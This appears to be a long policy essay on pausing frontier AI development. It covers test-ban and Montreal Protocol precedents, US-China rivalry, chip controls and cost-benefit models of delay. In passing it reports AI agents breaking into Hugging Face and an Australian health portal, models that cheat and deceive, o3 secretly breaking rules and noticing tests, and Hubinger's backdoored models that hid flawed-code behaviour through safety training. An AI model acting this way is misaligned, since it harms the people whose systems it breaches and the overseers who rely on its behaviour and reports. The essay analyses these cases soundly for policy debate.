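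An expiry date would prevent either government from imposing the ban for ever. But if the ban lapsed after three years unless both governments renewed it, either could end it by doing nothing, perhaps during a quarrel about something else. Companies would also prepare for the date by stockpiling chips and ideas. Treaties without an expiry date can end too. The missile agreement that Reagan and Gorbachev signed in 1987 was supposed to last indefinitely, but the United States left it in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating.

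### Test bans, gene splicing and the ozone layer

Governments and scientists have restricted dangerous technologies before, with varying success. It helps to ask how anyone knew who was complying and what those who complied had to give up.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. These chemicals drift around the world and stay in the air for decades, so scientists can measure them without entering factories. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned gas had started rising again. The following year they traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell. Compliance was also fairly cheap, because few companies made the chemicals and they could develop substitutes to sell instead. Members stopped trading the chemicals with countries that stayed outside, which gave those countries a reason to join. The MIRI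 draft uses the same incentive with chips. But no substitute exists for a frontier model, and an AI company that stopped training would give up its main reason for raising money.

Biologists have paused research without inspectors. In 1974 Paul Berg and other leading researchers asked their colleagues to hold off on certain experiments that combined the DNA of different organisms. They met the next year at Asilomar, in California, and replaced the moratorium with safety rules that still prohibited the most dangerous work. The field was small, its members knew one another, and most of them depended on public grants that they could lose. By waiting, they lost a few months and perhaps a prize. The biotechnology industry barely existed, so no investors were demanding a return. Asilomar is an encouraging example of a pause that ended on schedule, with rules that loosened as the evidence came in,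 but it is a much less encouraging model for companies with billions of dollars at stake.

The nuclear test bans are the closest match, because the countries involved were rivals and expected each other to cheat. The 1963 treaty prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them. It left out underground tests, largely because they were hard to detect and to tell from earthquakes. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. They then argued for years over how to calculate the size of an explosion from the tremor it caused, and the limit formally took effect only in 1990, after they had agreed on better ways to measure it. A cap in FLOP could cause similar disputes, since inspectors would often have to infer the total from how many chips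 a site had and how long they ran.

The 1963 test ban covered the nuclear tests that negotiators knew how to detect and left underground tests for later. A pause on the same principle would begin with the largest data centres, where satellites, sales records and inspectors could provide most of the verification within weeks, and would extend to smaller ones as the checks improved. The risk is that work would shift to whatever the pause didn't cover. After 1963 the nuclear powers moved their testing underground, where they carried out most of the tests in history. AI companies that could no longer train bigger models would have a strong incentive to invest in better algorithms and AI-run research, which nobody yet knows how to inspect.

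## Would China slow down too?

When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slower pace in September 2026, Donald Trump answered that America was leading China and should stay ahead, because "whoever wins AI wins", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). Mike Johnson gives the same reason for opposing hurried regulation. JD Vance described the fear more vividly in a 2025 interview with the *New York Times*, wondering whether a pause that China ignored would leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." None of the three has set out the whole argument, but it seems to run as follows:

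1. The country that first builds very powerful AI will gain a decisive advantage over the others.
2. China will not stop trying to build it.
3. So if America pauses, China will take the lead, and the advantage with it.

The claim that China will not stop can mean two things. One is that China would carry on if the United States stopped by itself, which is very likely. The other is that China would carry on even if the United States offered to stop on condition that China did too. Only the second claim, which is less obvious, counts against a coordinated pause. Politicians who mention China rarely say which one they mean.

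### What would the winner get?

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman accept that superintelligence could give one country a decisive military advantage, but argue that racing for it would be a mistake. A government that expects a rival to become unbeatable has a strong reason to attack first, and the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. A race also leaves less time to make the system controllable, and an AI that could defeat the Chinese army could do terrible damage if its makers lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge of it might no longer have to answer to voters. All three dangers grow with the military advantage that superintelligence would provide. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in something like the assurance game between companies, in which both would rather stop together than race.

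Their conclusion depends heavily on leaders' beliefs. Trump calls warnings of catastrophe a hoax, and a president who expects superintelligence to obey whoever builds it has less reason to fear the race. A lead in AI could also be valuable without being decisive. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, says America's lead is its best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He has a point, since a country with better models can find and fix flaws in its hospitals' software before an attacker finds them. But this benefit hardly justifies accepting a serious risk of extinction to keep the lead.

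Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different way to prevent a race in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that if a great power tried to build an AI that could dominate its rivals, those rivals would sabotage the project, first by covert cyberattack and, if that failed, by bombing the data centres. Since each side knows this, the threat should deter both from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To make it more stable, they want governments to say in advance what they would attack and how, to build data centres far from cities, and to allow some inspections.

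Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, then at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, replied in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that everyone can see a nuclear attack, but spies would have to judge from outside when a rival's AI research had gone too far. A government that guessed wrong would either strike too late or strike too early and risk an unnecessary war. Sabotage might also delay the developer by only a few months if it had copies of its model elsewhere.

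The break-in at Hugging Face makes the first of these problems look worse. Even OpenAI didn't realise at first that its own agents were probably responsible, so a foreign intelligence service could easily misread what is happening inside an AI company. Defenders of the scheme can answer that the fear of sabotage may be enough to deter a government, even if sabotage would often fail. But that fear only makes an obvious bid for dominance less attractive, and doesn't stop two countries from advancing side by side towards systems that neither can control. By November 2026, Hendrycks himself was calling for a pause.

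In *China's AI Strategy*, the Chinese political economist Di contrasts America's pursuit of "the singularity", when machines surpass people, with China's effort to put AI to practical use. He expects the two countries to compete for the rest of the world's customers, and wants China to win them with cheap, open models. If he is right, arriving first matters much less, and an American pause on the largest training runs would give China less of an advantage than Trump fears, though American companies might still lose business.

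### What Chinese officials have rejected

In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei wrote that pacing AI across the world would need China's cooperation. He also asked the US government for measures that are in some tension with seeking that cooperation: keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, stopping smuggling, and preventing Chinese companies from *distilling* American models, which means training a cheaper model on a better one's answers.

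The reaction in China was hostile. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance (The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development*, 2026). An editorial in the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, told the same paper that Amodei was contradicting himself by seeking China's help while trying to widen the American lead (Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*).

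These critics objected mostly to the restrictions on China. Guo said that all parties should work together on AI. The editorial argued for including China, warning that its exclusion would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development". None of this is an offer to slow down, and a state newspaper's editorial is not government policy. But these reactions don't prove that China has refused a mutual slowdown, because Amodei's essay didn't offer one on equal terms.

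A much older proposal failed for a similar reason. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to put atomic energy under international control. America would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, and in the meantime nobody else could build any. The Soviet government wanted the American bombs destroyed first. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Historians disagree about whether Stalin would have accepted any plan, so fairer terms might not have worked either. But the failure suggests that a country that is behind may see a freeze as a way to keep it behind.

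Chinese leaders say they take the dangers of AI seriously. Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier, told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that nobody can press the accelerator with confidence unless the brakes work. Xi Jinping said in November 2026 that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Some leading Chinese scientists have gone further. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the technology company Baidu, signed a statement in Beijing in 2024 with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It proposed that no AI should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Yao and Zhang, who are influential but don't set policy, also signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence.

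China has stricter laws than America on which AI products the public can use. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with regulators before offering most chatbots to the public. The assessors check for discrimination and breaches of privacy, and above all for content the Communist Party dislikes. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated material. But the 2023 rules exempt research and models that aren't offered to the public, so they would not stop a laboratory from training a dangerous system or using it to build a better one. A government framework published in 2025 lists loss of control among the risks of AI, but it isn't binding.

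Chinese officials already decide which models reach the market, so they could probably enforce a pause at home more easily than American officials could, but they have shown little sign of wanting to. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, who introduces the English translation of Di's essay, says the leadership so far seems to favour adopting AI for specific uses over pursuing superintelligence. But some companies have larger ambitions. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that his company was working towards superintelligence.

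### How much lead is there to spend?

The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. In October 2025 it had estimated an average lag of about three months for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the two estimates are hard to reconcile, and neither is reliable to the nearest month.

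A lead of this kind is a budget that the United States could spend on caution. Suppose that China keeps advancing at its present speed and that American companies slow to a fraction *s* of theirs. China then draws level after

lead ÷ (1 − s)

With a seven-month lead and American companies at half speed, this gives 7 ÷ 0.5, or 14 months.

| Speed of American companies | If the lead is 4 months | If it is 7 months | If it is 14 months |
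|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Level after 4 months | 7 months | 14 months |
| Half speed | 8 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| Three-quarters speed | 16 months | 28 months | 56 months |

Pacing makes the lead last longer than a pause does, but the lead allows the same total delay either way. After 14 months at half speed, American companies would have made seven months of progress and lost the other seven, which is their average lead. Amodei hopes that slowing down would give "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability, according to The Indian Express. That delay would be about two to three and a half times the average lead.

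The real budget could be larger. Some Chinese developers seem to catch up partly by distilling American models, and in September American security agencies accused them of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to do so. Ed Zitron told MyJoyOnline that if American companies stopped training, their products would be "captured in amber and distilled by Chinese labs". That would help Chinese companies catch up, but copying a model is a poor way to get far beyond it, so they would probably slow down as they got close. American companies also keep some of their best models to themselves for a while, which hides part of their lead.

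However, the average is nearly a year old, and by some measures Chinese models were already just as capable in September, The Korea Times noted. A seven-month lead might also matter much more than it does today if the leader's models were speeding up AI research by doing most of the work, and companies would then be more reluctant to give up any of it.

Even so, these figures are enough to reject the race argument against a short pause. If every American developer had matched the six-week delay that Anthropic announced in November, they would have used up about a fifth of a seven-month lead. The argument is much stronger against a pause of a year or more, unless China pauses too.

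### Do chip controls help or hurt?

Amodei proposes widening the US lead over China. Companies need advanced chips to train models, run them for customers and try out new ideas, so a country with fewer chips should fall behind in all three. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the best AI chips and the equipment for making them. Amodei thinks tighter controls could widen the lead significantly over the next three to five years, which would leave more time for safety and give China more reason to negotiate.

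His timetable is a problem because a lead that grows over several years would come too late to allow a slowdown now. According to The Indian Express, he also warns that within six to twelve months, misaligned agents could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

The controls also have gaps. Smugglers have taken large numbers of chips into China, and Chinese developers have rented others in foreign data centres. The US government has been inconsistent too. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful though no longer leading chip, to approved Chinese buyers. Lau and colleagues report that officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips by 11 May, according to licensing records released in November 2026. That is close to MIRI's researchers' upper estimate of smuggled chips. None of the approved chips had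 shipped by 11 May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending H200s to China. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule against overseas rentals, and Johnson and the Democratic leader in the House, Hakeem Jeffries, want Congress to add more chip restrictions to the annual defence bill.

Opponents make two arguments against the controls. The first is that they drive China to make its own chips. Trump made this argument in WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), saying "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves." Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chipmaking, so the controls may work well for some time. But if China did build its own supply, foreign inspectors would find it harder to count new chips, which would make a pause harder to verify.

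The other argument is that a country can't expect a rival's trust while holding it back. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the November rule. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the *Global Times* that the United States had to take concrete steps to deal with the "negative factors" it had introduced.

The objection is reasonable, but events don't support its strongest version, that the controls make agreement impossible. Xi still discussed AI safety with Trump when they met three days after the new rule came out. Neither had to give anything up to talk, though, so the meeting is weaker evidence that they could agree to a real limit. The controls could even help secure an agreement if the United States were willing to relax them in return, for instance by selling chips that stay in data centres open to inspectors. That won't be possible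 if Congress makes the controls permanent, as one of the bills now before it would do for the most advanced chips.

### A hotline and a dialogue

The US and Chinese governments have been talking about AI for most of 2026, with modest results. Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that Trump and Xi discussed guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing. Officials from the two countries held talks on AI in September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) calls these talks the first AI dialogue between the two countries.

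After that visit, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical, but the Americans wrote "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for any AI, where the Chinese wrote "AI". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said in November he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

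An incident channel between the US and China could prevent an accident from turning into a war. If an American company's agents broke out of a test and into a Chinese power grid, Chinese officials would have to decide quickly whether it was an attack. In a milder case, the government of Australia, a US ally, said that an OpenAI agent had breached one of its health data portals. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on incidents that cause physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

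Neither step seems to have happened yet. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The governments could also share only what they knew, which might be very little just after an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

The governments had promised another round of the dialogue by the end of November. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, but neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue or published any results from one. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Xi and Joe Biden had agreed more narrowly in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear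 weapons. By late November neither government had explained how the new understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

Trump also announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", because the technology "may be too super". He gave no details. This was a considerable change, since he had spent the autumn arguing that guardrails would help China, and it weakens the claim that the two countries could never agree on anything. But a shared rule about military decisions, or even about testing, would let both countries keep racing. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may already be near the most the relationship allows. He says China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

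### Pausing alone and pausing together

Leaders who refuse to slow down while China carries on may be willing to do so if China slows down too, but few have said publicly whether they would. Demis Hassabis told an interviewer at Davos in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if every other company and country joined. Amodei opposes an American slowdown that leaves Chinese companies free to advance, and doubts that anyone could verify a full global pause. But he would like the two countries to begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons, and perhaps work up to a shared "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement.

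Trump and Xi, whose positions matter most, have not said whether they would slow AI development. Trump's phrase "joint guardrails" could mean almost anything, and Xi speaks of coordination and human control without mentioning how fast AI should be developed.

A mutual pause would keep the United States ahead of China, so an American president who worries about losing the race would have less reason to refuse it than to refuse a unilateral pause. Xi would have more reason than the president to refuse, because China would stay in second place for as long as the pause lasted. He would probably want something in return, such as chips, access to American models for medicine and industry, or an equal say in when the pause ends. American politicians who want both a mutual pause and ever tighter export controls have not explained why China would agree.

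Governments have made conditional offers before. In August 1958, Dwight Eisenhower said that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons for a year once negotiations on a test ban began, provided the Soviet Union stopped too. The Soviet Union tested two more bombs in early November and then stopped. Without any treaty or inspectors, neither country tested again until the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. In 1985, Mikhail Gorbachev halted Soviet tests and invited the United States to do the same. Ronald Reagan declined, and the Soviet Union resumed testing after about eighteen months.

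An American president would risk fairly little by making an offer like Eisenhower's. If Xi refused, or accepted and then broke his word, American companies could start training again. The loss would depend on how quickly somebody noticed, and a lead of several months leaves some room for delay. Critics could reasonably object that the offer would make the United States look weak, or that China would use the time to catch up in secret. But American politicians have so far mostly assumed that China will never stop, and the offer would test that assumption.

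## Would a pause do more good than harm?

If Xi accepted such an offer, every other country joined and nobody cheated, the world would get, say, two years without a more capable AI model. Those years would be worth having only if people used them to make AI safer and the pause didn't do more damage than it prevented.

### What the extra time is for

Dario Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because nobody could say what developers would do with the time. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently on their own and weren't capable of serious deception or hacking, so slowing down to study their alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models do cheat, deceive and break into computers, so researchers can observe the failures that matter, look for their causes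 and test fixes. Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two, and he believes that spending it on this work could greatly reduce the risk.

He is probably right about today's models but a little unfair about those of 2023. Research on weak systems can prove useful later. Paul Christiano and his colleagues first tested their method of training AI on human feedback in 2017, on Atari games and simulated robots, and it later became standard for chatbots. The shared safety rules that the 2023 letter asked for didn't require a more capable model either, and rules on how to contain a hacking test would have been useful in July 2026.

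Extra time would also let companies make their models harder to steal, outside testers examine them without the pressure of a release date, and legislatures update the law. Amodei also wants time for the public to decide how society should use AI. Some people doubt that this decision is urgent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes their view that only alignment has to come first, because an aligned superintelligence could help solve everything else. But an obedient superintelligence would help whoever it obeys, and if that is one company or one president, the public may not get another chance to decide.

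### Does research turn time into lower risk?

Nobody has measured how much a year of safety research lowers the chance of extinction, and it's hard to see how anyone could. Researchers can only measure smaller things, and the results are mixed.

In September 2025, OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research reported that they had trained OpenAI's o3 model to follow written rules against secretly breaking instructions. In their tests, a few months of work cut the rate of such behaviour from 13% to 0.4%. However, the trained model also remarked more often that it was being tested. Models that notice a test tend to behave better, so some of the improvement may disappear outside the laboratory.

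In a more discouraging 2024 experiment, Evan Hubinger and his colleagues trained models to write safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws if it gave the year as 2024. Their important finding was that standard safety training failed to remove this behavior, and one method seemed to teach the models to hide it better.

The evidence seems better for security, where OpenAI says it fixed flaws during its September pause. Outsiders can check this sort of progress fairly easily by testing whether a patch blocks an attack.

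A pause would let researchers keep studying the same models. That is a good reason to expect more from a year of research during a pause than from an ordinary year, though we can't tell from it how much more. Sceptics could point out that researchers have had more than three years since GPT-4, and the worst incident came at the end of them. But the models were becoming far more capable all that time, so the researchers were always studying something new.

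### Why some people want a much longer halt

David Krueger, the Montreal researcher, welcomed the calls to slow down but told Vennavally-Rao that the world needs "an immediate, indefinite international moratorium". On this view, a pause of a year or two only postpones the disaster. If AI starts to do most AI research after the pause, several years of progress could happen in one, and lessons from the models of 2026 would quickly go out of date. Researchers also can't learn from a model too weak to take over how it would behave once it was strong enough.

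Even the halt in MIRI's draft treaty isn't meant to be permanent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. They suggest that genetically engineered people of extraordinary intelligence could first help to make it safe. Those people would have to be born and grow up, so they couldn't help before the 2050s.

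Krueger's side has the better argument if alignment is very hard, and nobody knows whether it is. But a long halt needs some way to tell when it has succeeded. The most obvious way is to use evidence from weaker models, which people who distrust that evidence have ruled out. A shorter, renewable pause would let governments see what the first year produced before deciding whether to extend it. Krueger could fairly answer that governments under commercial pressure would stop renewing it too soon.

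### Two early essays

Many of the arguments for and against a pause are older than the 2023 letter. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, published *Let's think about slowing down AI* in December 2022, when most people who worried about extinction thought a slowdown was hopeless. She argued that societies hold back valuable technologies all the time, such as human cloning. US regulators blocked human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria for decades, although the infection kills about half a million people a year. The vaccine example shows that restraint is possible, but also that it can be a terrible mistake.

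Nora Belrose, then at the research group EleutherAI, made the opposite case in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* in September 2023. She thought alignment was going rather well, and argued that alignment researchers learn by experimenting on real models, so a pause would send them back to theory. She also expected a dangerous jump in AI capabilities when the pause ended, and thought work would move to less careful countries.

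Parts of both essays are now out of date. Grace complained that hardly anyone took slowing down seriously, but the heads of three leading companies are now asking for a slowdown. Belrose's optimism about alignment looks much weaker since agents broke into Hugging Face, though her warning about a sudden jump has held up better.

### Stored-up chips and ideas

If a pause stops only large training runs, factories keep making chips and researchers keep finding better training methods. When the pause ends, a company can use the additional chips and better methods all at once.

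Epoch AI has estimated that developers increase the compute in their largest training runs four- to fivefold each year, on top of the threefold yearly gain from better methods. At the lower rate, the two together multiply effective compute by 12 each year. The table shows what happens to this growth over two years.

| What the pause stops | Yearly growth in what developers could train | Jump after two years |
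|---|---|---|
| Large training runs only | 12 times | 144 times |
| Large runs and new AI chips | 3 times | 9 times |
| Large runs, new chips and half of the progress in methods | 1.7 times | 3 times |

Without a pause, developers would also reach 144 times in two years, but they would build several models along the way and see what went wrong with each. The danger of a pause comes from skipping those models. Bostrom adds that the public would have had no chance to adapt to the weaker systems.

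Governments could avoid most of the jump by lifting the limit gradually. If they let the largest permitted run grow fourfold every six months, the 144-fold increase would take about two years. They would need to keep inspecting throughout, and companies with idle chips would object strongly. The objection is therefore serious for a long training ban that ends overnight, but not for a short one, because a six-month pause would lead to a jump of only about three and a half times.

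### Studying models that don't exist yet

Belrose's point about learning from real models still has some merit. In Hubinger's experiment, the hidden behaviour was hardest to remove from the largest models, so a team that studied only small ones would have been too optimistic about removing it. A pause on training would prevent researchers from making more discoveries of this kind.

A pause does leave researchers the models they already have. Amodei describes these as an almost endless gold mine, and researchers have not finished explaining why current agents cheat. Eventually they would learn less from another month with the same models. It might then be best to allow one modestly more capable generation of models, then pause again to study it. Researchers could well learn more from five two-year pauses than from one ten-year pause.

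### Careful companies and careless ones

The usual objection to a pause is that careful developers would stop while careless ones carried on. If every developer observed the pause, that problem would disappear, but two others would remain.

First, a limit gives the companies that are behind time to catch up. If nobody may train a model more capable than today's best, a company seven months behind can keep working until it matches that model. After two years, a dozen companies might be level, and in Armstrong et al.'s race model, more rivals means less safety. A rule that froze every company at its own present level would prevent this, but the companies and countries that are behind would hate it. The more promising answer is to have binding safety rules ready before the race restarts.

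A pause could also do harm if it allows exemptions. Bostrom warns that an exception for national security would push AI work into the military, where there is more interest in destructive uses, less openness, and perhaps less skill at alignment. Such a pause could make the world more dangerous even if everyone obeyed it. Leaving out the exception is the obvious solution, but probably the hardest one to get a government to accept.

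### Would the money come back?

*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* (wolajacy, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong on 30 November 2026, argues that a pause might end AI development altogether. According to the essay, AI advances because chips improve and investment rises, and the investment depends on momentum. The essay argues that investors scare easily and will be hard to bring back once they leave, so progress will then depend on chips alone. wolajacy thinks that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

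Chips alone would indeed be slow. If their power doubles every two years, as Moore's law has it, they take two years to provide the growth in compute that developers have lately achieved in six months. But the argument leaves out better methods. If those went on improving threefold a year, overall progress would continue at a little more than half its recent speed. (It would probably be slower than that, since researchers need salaries and computers too.)

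Investors abandoned AI in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and both times they took years to return. They would have more reason to stay during a pause, because companies could keep selling their existing models. Anthropic's share price rose after its six-week delay, but that is weak evidence of how shareholders would react to a two-year halt.

This objection also conflicts with the one about stored-up chips, because stockpiling chips takes the investment that a pause would supposedly drive away. If investors leave, there will be far fewer chips to use when the pause ends. A pause could cause some of both problems, but an opponent can't claim the full force of both objections.

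### What a year's delay costs

Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If AI is going to cure diseases, some people will die because of a delay, and a fair assessment of a pause has to include those deaths.

About 60 million people die each year out of 8.2 billion, or 0.7%. Let *f* be the share of those deaths that more advanced AI would prevent. A year's delay then costs *f* × 60 million lives. If the delay also lowers the chance of extinction, it saves that reduction × 8.2 billion lives on average. The two are equal when

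reduction in extinction risk = 0.7 × *f* percentage points

If AI would prevent half of all deaths, for example, a one-year delay is worthwhile for people alive today when it cuts extinction risk by more than 0.35 percentage points.

| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Cut needed from a year's delay | If the risk is 10%, research must remove | If the risk is 1%, research must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
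| All | 0.7 points | 7% of it | 70% of it |
| Half | 0.35 points | 3.5% of it | 35% of it |
| A tenth | 0.07 points | 0.7% of it | 7% of it |

For someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10%, a one-year pause is justified even if it reduces that risk only modestly. At 1%, the pause has to reduce the risk a lot unless AI's medical benefits are small. At 0.01%, Yann LeCun's upper limit, even removing the risk entirely would justify a delay of only about five days if AI could prevent every death.

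*f* should include only the deaths that the postponed models would prevent, since doctors and drug companies could keep using today's models during a pause. Slow clinical trials would delay the cures, but they don't make *f* smaller, because a pause would still add another year to the wait.

The sum leaves out a good deal.

| Left out | Which way it pushes |
|---|---|
| Extinction would kill children, while most people who die in an ordinary year are old and lose fewer years | Towards waiting |
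| Future generations, for those who count them | Towards waiting |
| An AI takeover that people survive | Towards waiting |
| AI might let the people it saves live far longer than anyone does now | Towards building sooner |
| Pain and poverty that AI could relieve | Towards building sooner |
| Other disasters that AI could prevent, such as pandemics | Towards building sooner |
| Dangers created by the pause, including a sudden jump at the end | Towards building sooner |

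Yudkowsky and Soares answer the argument about the sick in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say that even people who cared only about the dying should prefer other methods, such as preserving brains in the hope of reviving them later. Nobody has ever revived a preserved brain, so this reply is weak. Their stronger reply is that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to endanger their families for the chance of a cure.

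### Jones's growth model

Charles Jones, the Stanford economist who calculated how much to spend on reducing the risk, had earlier asked how much risk to accept. In his first model, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that AI raises consumption by 10% for every year society uses it, but that each year also brings a small chance of extinction. Society should keep using AI as long as

value of a year of life < growth rate ÷ yearly risk

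He measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption. For an average American, a year of life is worth about six years of consumption, since people behave as though it were worth $250,000 and they consume about $40,000 a year. This ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose.

If the yearly risk is 1%, the right-hand side is 10, so society should start using AI and stop when the value of life has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly the satisfaction from extra income falls as people get richer. If every doubling of income adds as much satisfaction as the last, society should use AI for 40 years, which would make it 55 times richer but carry a one in three chance of killing everyone. Economists usually assume that the satisfaction from extra income falls faster than this, so that total satisfaction approaches a ceiling. Under one standard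 version of that assumption, society should stop after four and a half years, when it would be 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2%, the right-hand side is 5, which is already below the starting value of 6, so society should never start.

Jones's second model treats extinction as a single gamble that society takes when it adopts AI. The table shows the largest risk worth accepting, and how that limit changes if AI raises the average lifespan from 100 to 200 years and if it makes everyone infinitely rich immediately.

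| How fast extra money loses its appeal | 10% growth | 10% growth and doubled lifespans | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and doubled lifespans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| Fast | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| Very fast | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

In this model, if extra money quickly loses its value, even infinite wealth hardly changes how much risk people should accept, because someone whose well-being is already near its maximum gains little from another million dollars. Longer life matters much more because extra years don't lose their value in the same way. People should therefore accept a much higher chance of dying now in return for a lower chance in every later year.

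Caring more about the future makes society more cautious if lifespans stay the same. But if lifespans double, it can push the acceptable risk above 90%, because future people would live longer too. Jones gives a simpler case in which the same number of people are born each year. Doubling their lifespans doubles the number alive at any time, and a planner who values every year of life equally would accept a 50% chance of extinction to achieve this, which many people will take as a reason to distrust that way of valuing life.

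The model has a big gap as an argument against a pause, because it compares adopting AI only with never adopting it. If a few years of safety research would cut a 20% risk to 10%, waiting could be best even though 20% is below the limit, as Jones himself says. Tom Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* (2024) adds the option of pausing to the model. In 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code behind the original pause results, and in the corrected version some pauses are worthwhile after all.

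### Bostrom on when to launch

Bostrom's paper is about timing, and considers only the interests of people alive today. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. An average person has about 40 years left, but would have about 1,400 years if superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If the only choice is to launch it now or never, launching gives people more years on average unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97%. If it would add only 20 years to the average life, the limit is 33%.

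Hardly anyone proposes "never", so he then allows for waiting. In the basic version, people die at a constant rate until the launch, and safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these as the best delays:

| Share of remaining risk that research removes each year | Risk today is 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14 years |
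| 10% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting is pointless if research achieves almost nothing, and a short wait is enough if research is very fast. The longest delays come in between. In effect, the rule is to launch once the risk has fallen to

(death rate now − death rate after) ÷ (death rate now + rate of safety progress)

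With 10% progress a year, that comes to about 19%.

The answer depends heavily on the death rate. Bostrom uses 2.5% a year, which gives the average person 40 more years. But most deaths come late in life, and the share of people who die each year is 0.7%. Using 0.7% in his formula lowers the acceptable risk from 19% to just under 6%. If the risk starts at 20%, the best delay rises from eight months to about 12 years. Twelve years is an overestimate, since today's population would age during the wait and die faster, but the best delay would clearly still be measured in years.

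The formula also gives very different answers for different people. An 80-year-old American has roughly a 5% chance of dying within a year, and should accept a launch when the risk is nearly a third. A 40-year-old, whose chance of dying within a year is about 0.2%, should wait until the risk is about 1%. Bostrom acknowledges the conflict and argues that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from speed. He thinks that giving their interests extra weight would justify launching sooner.

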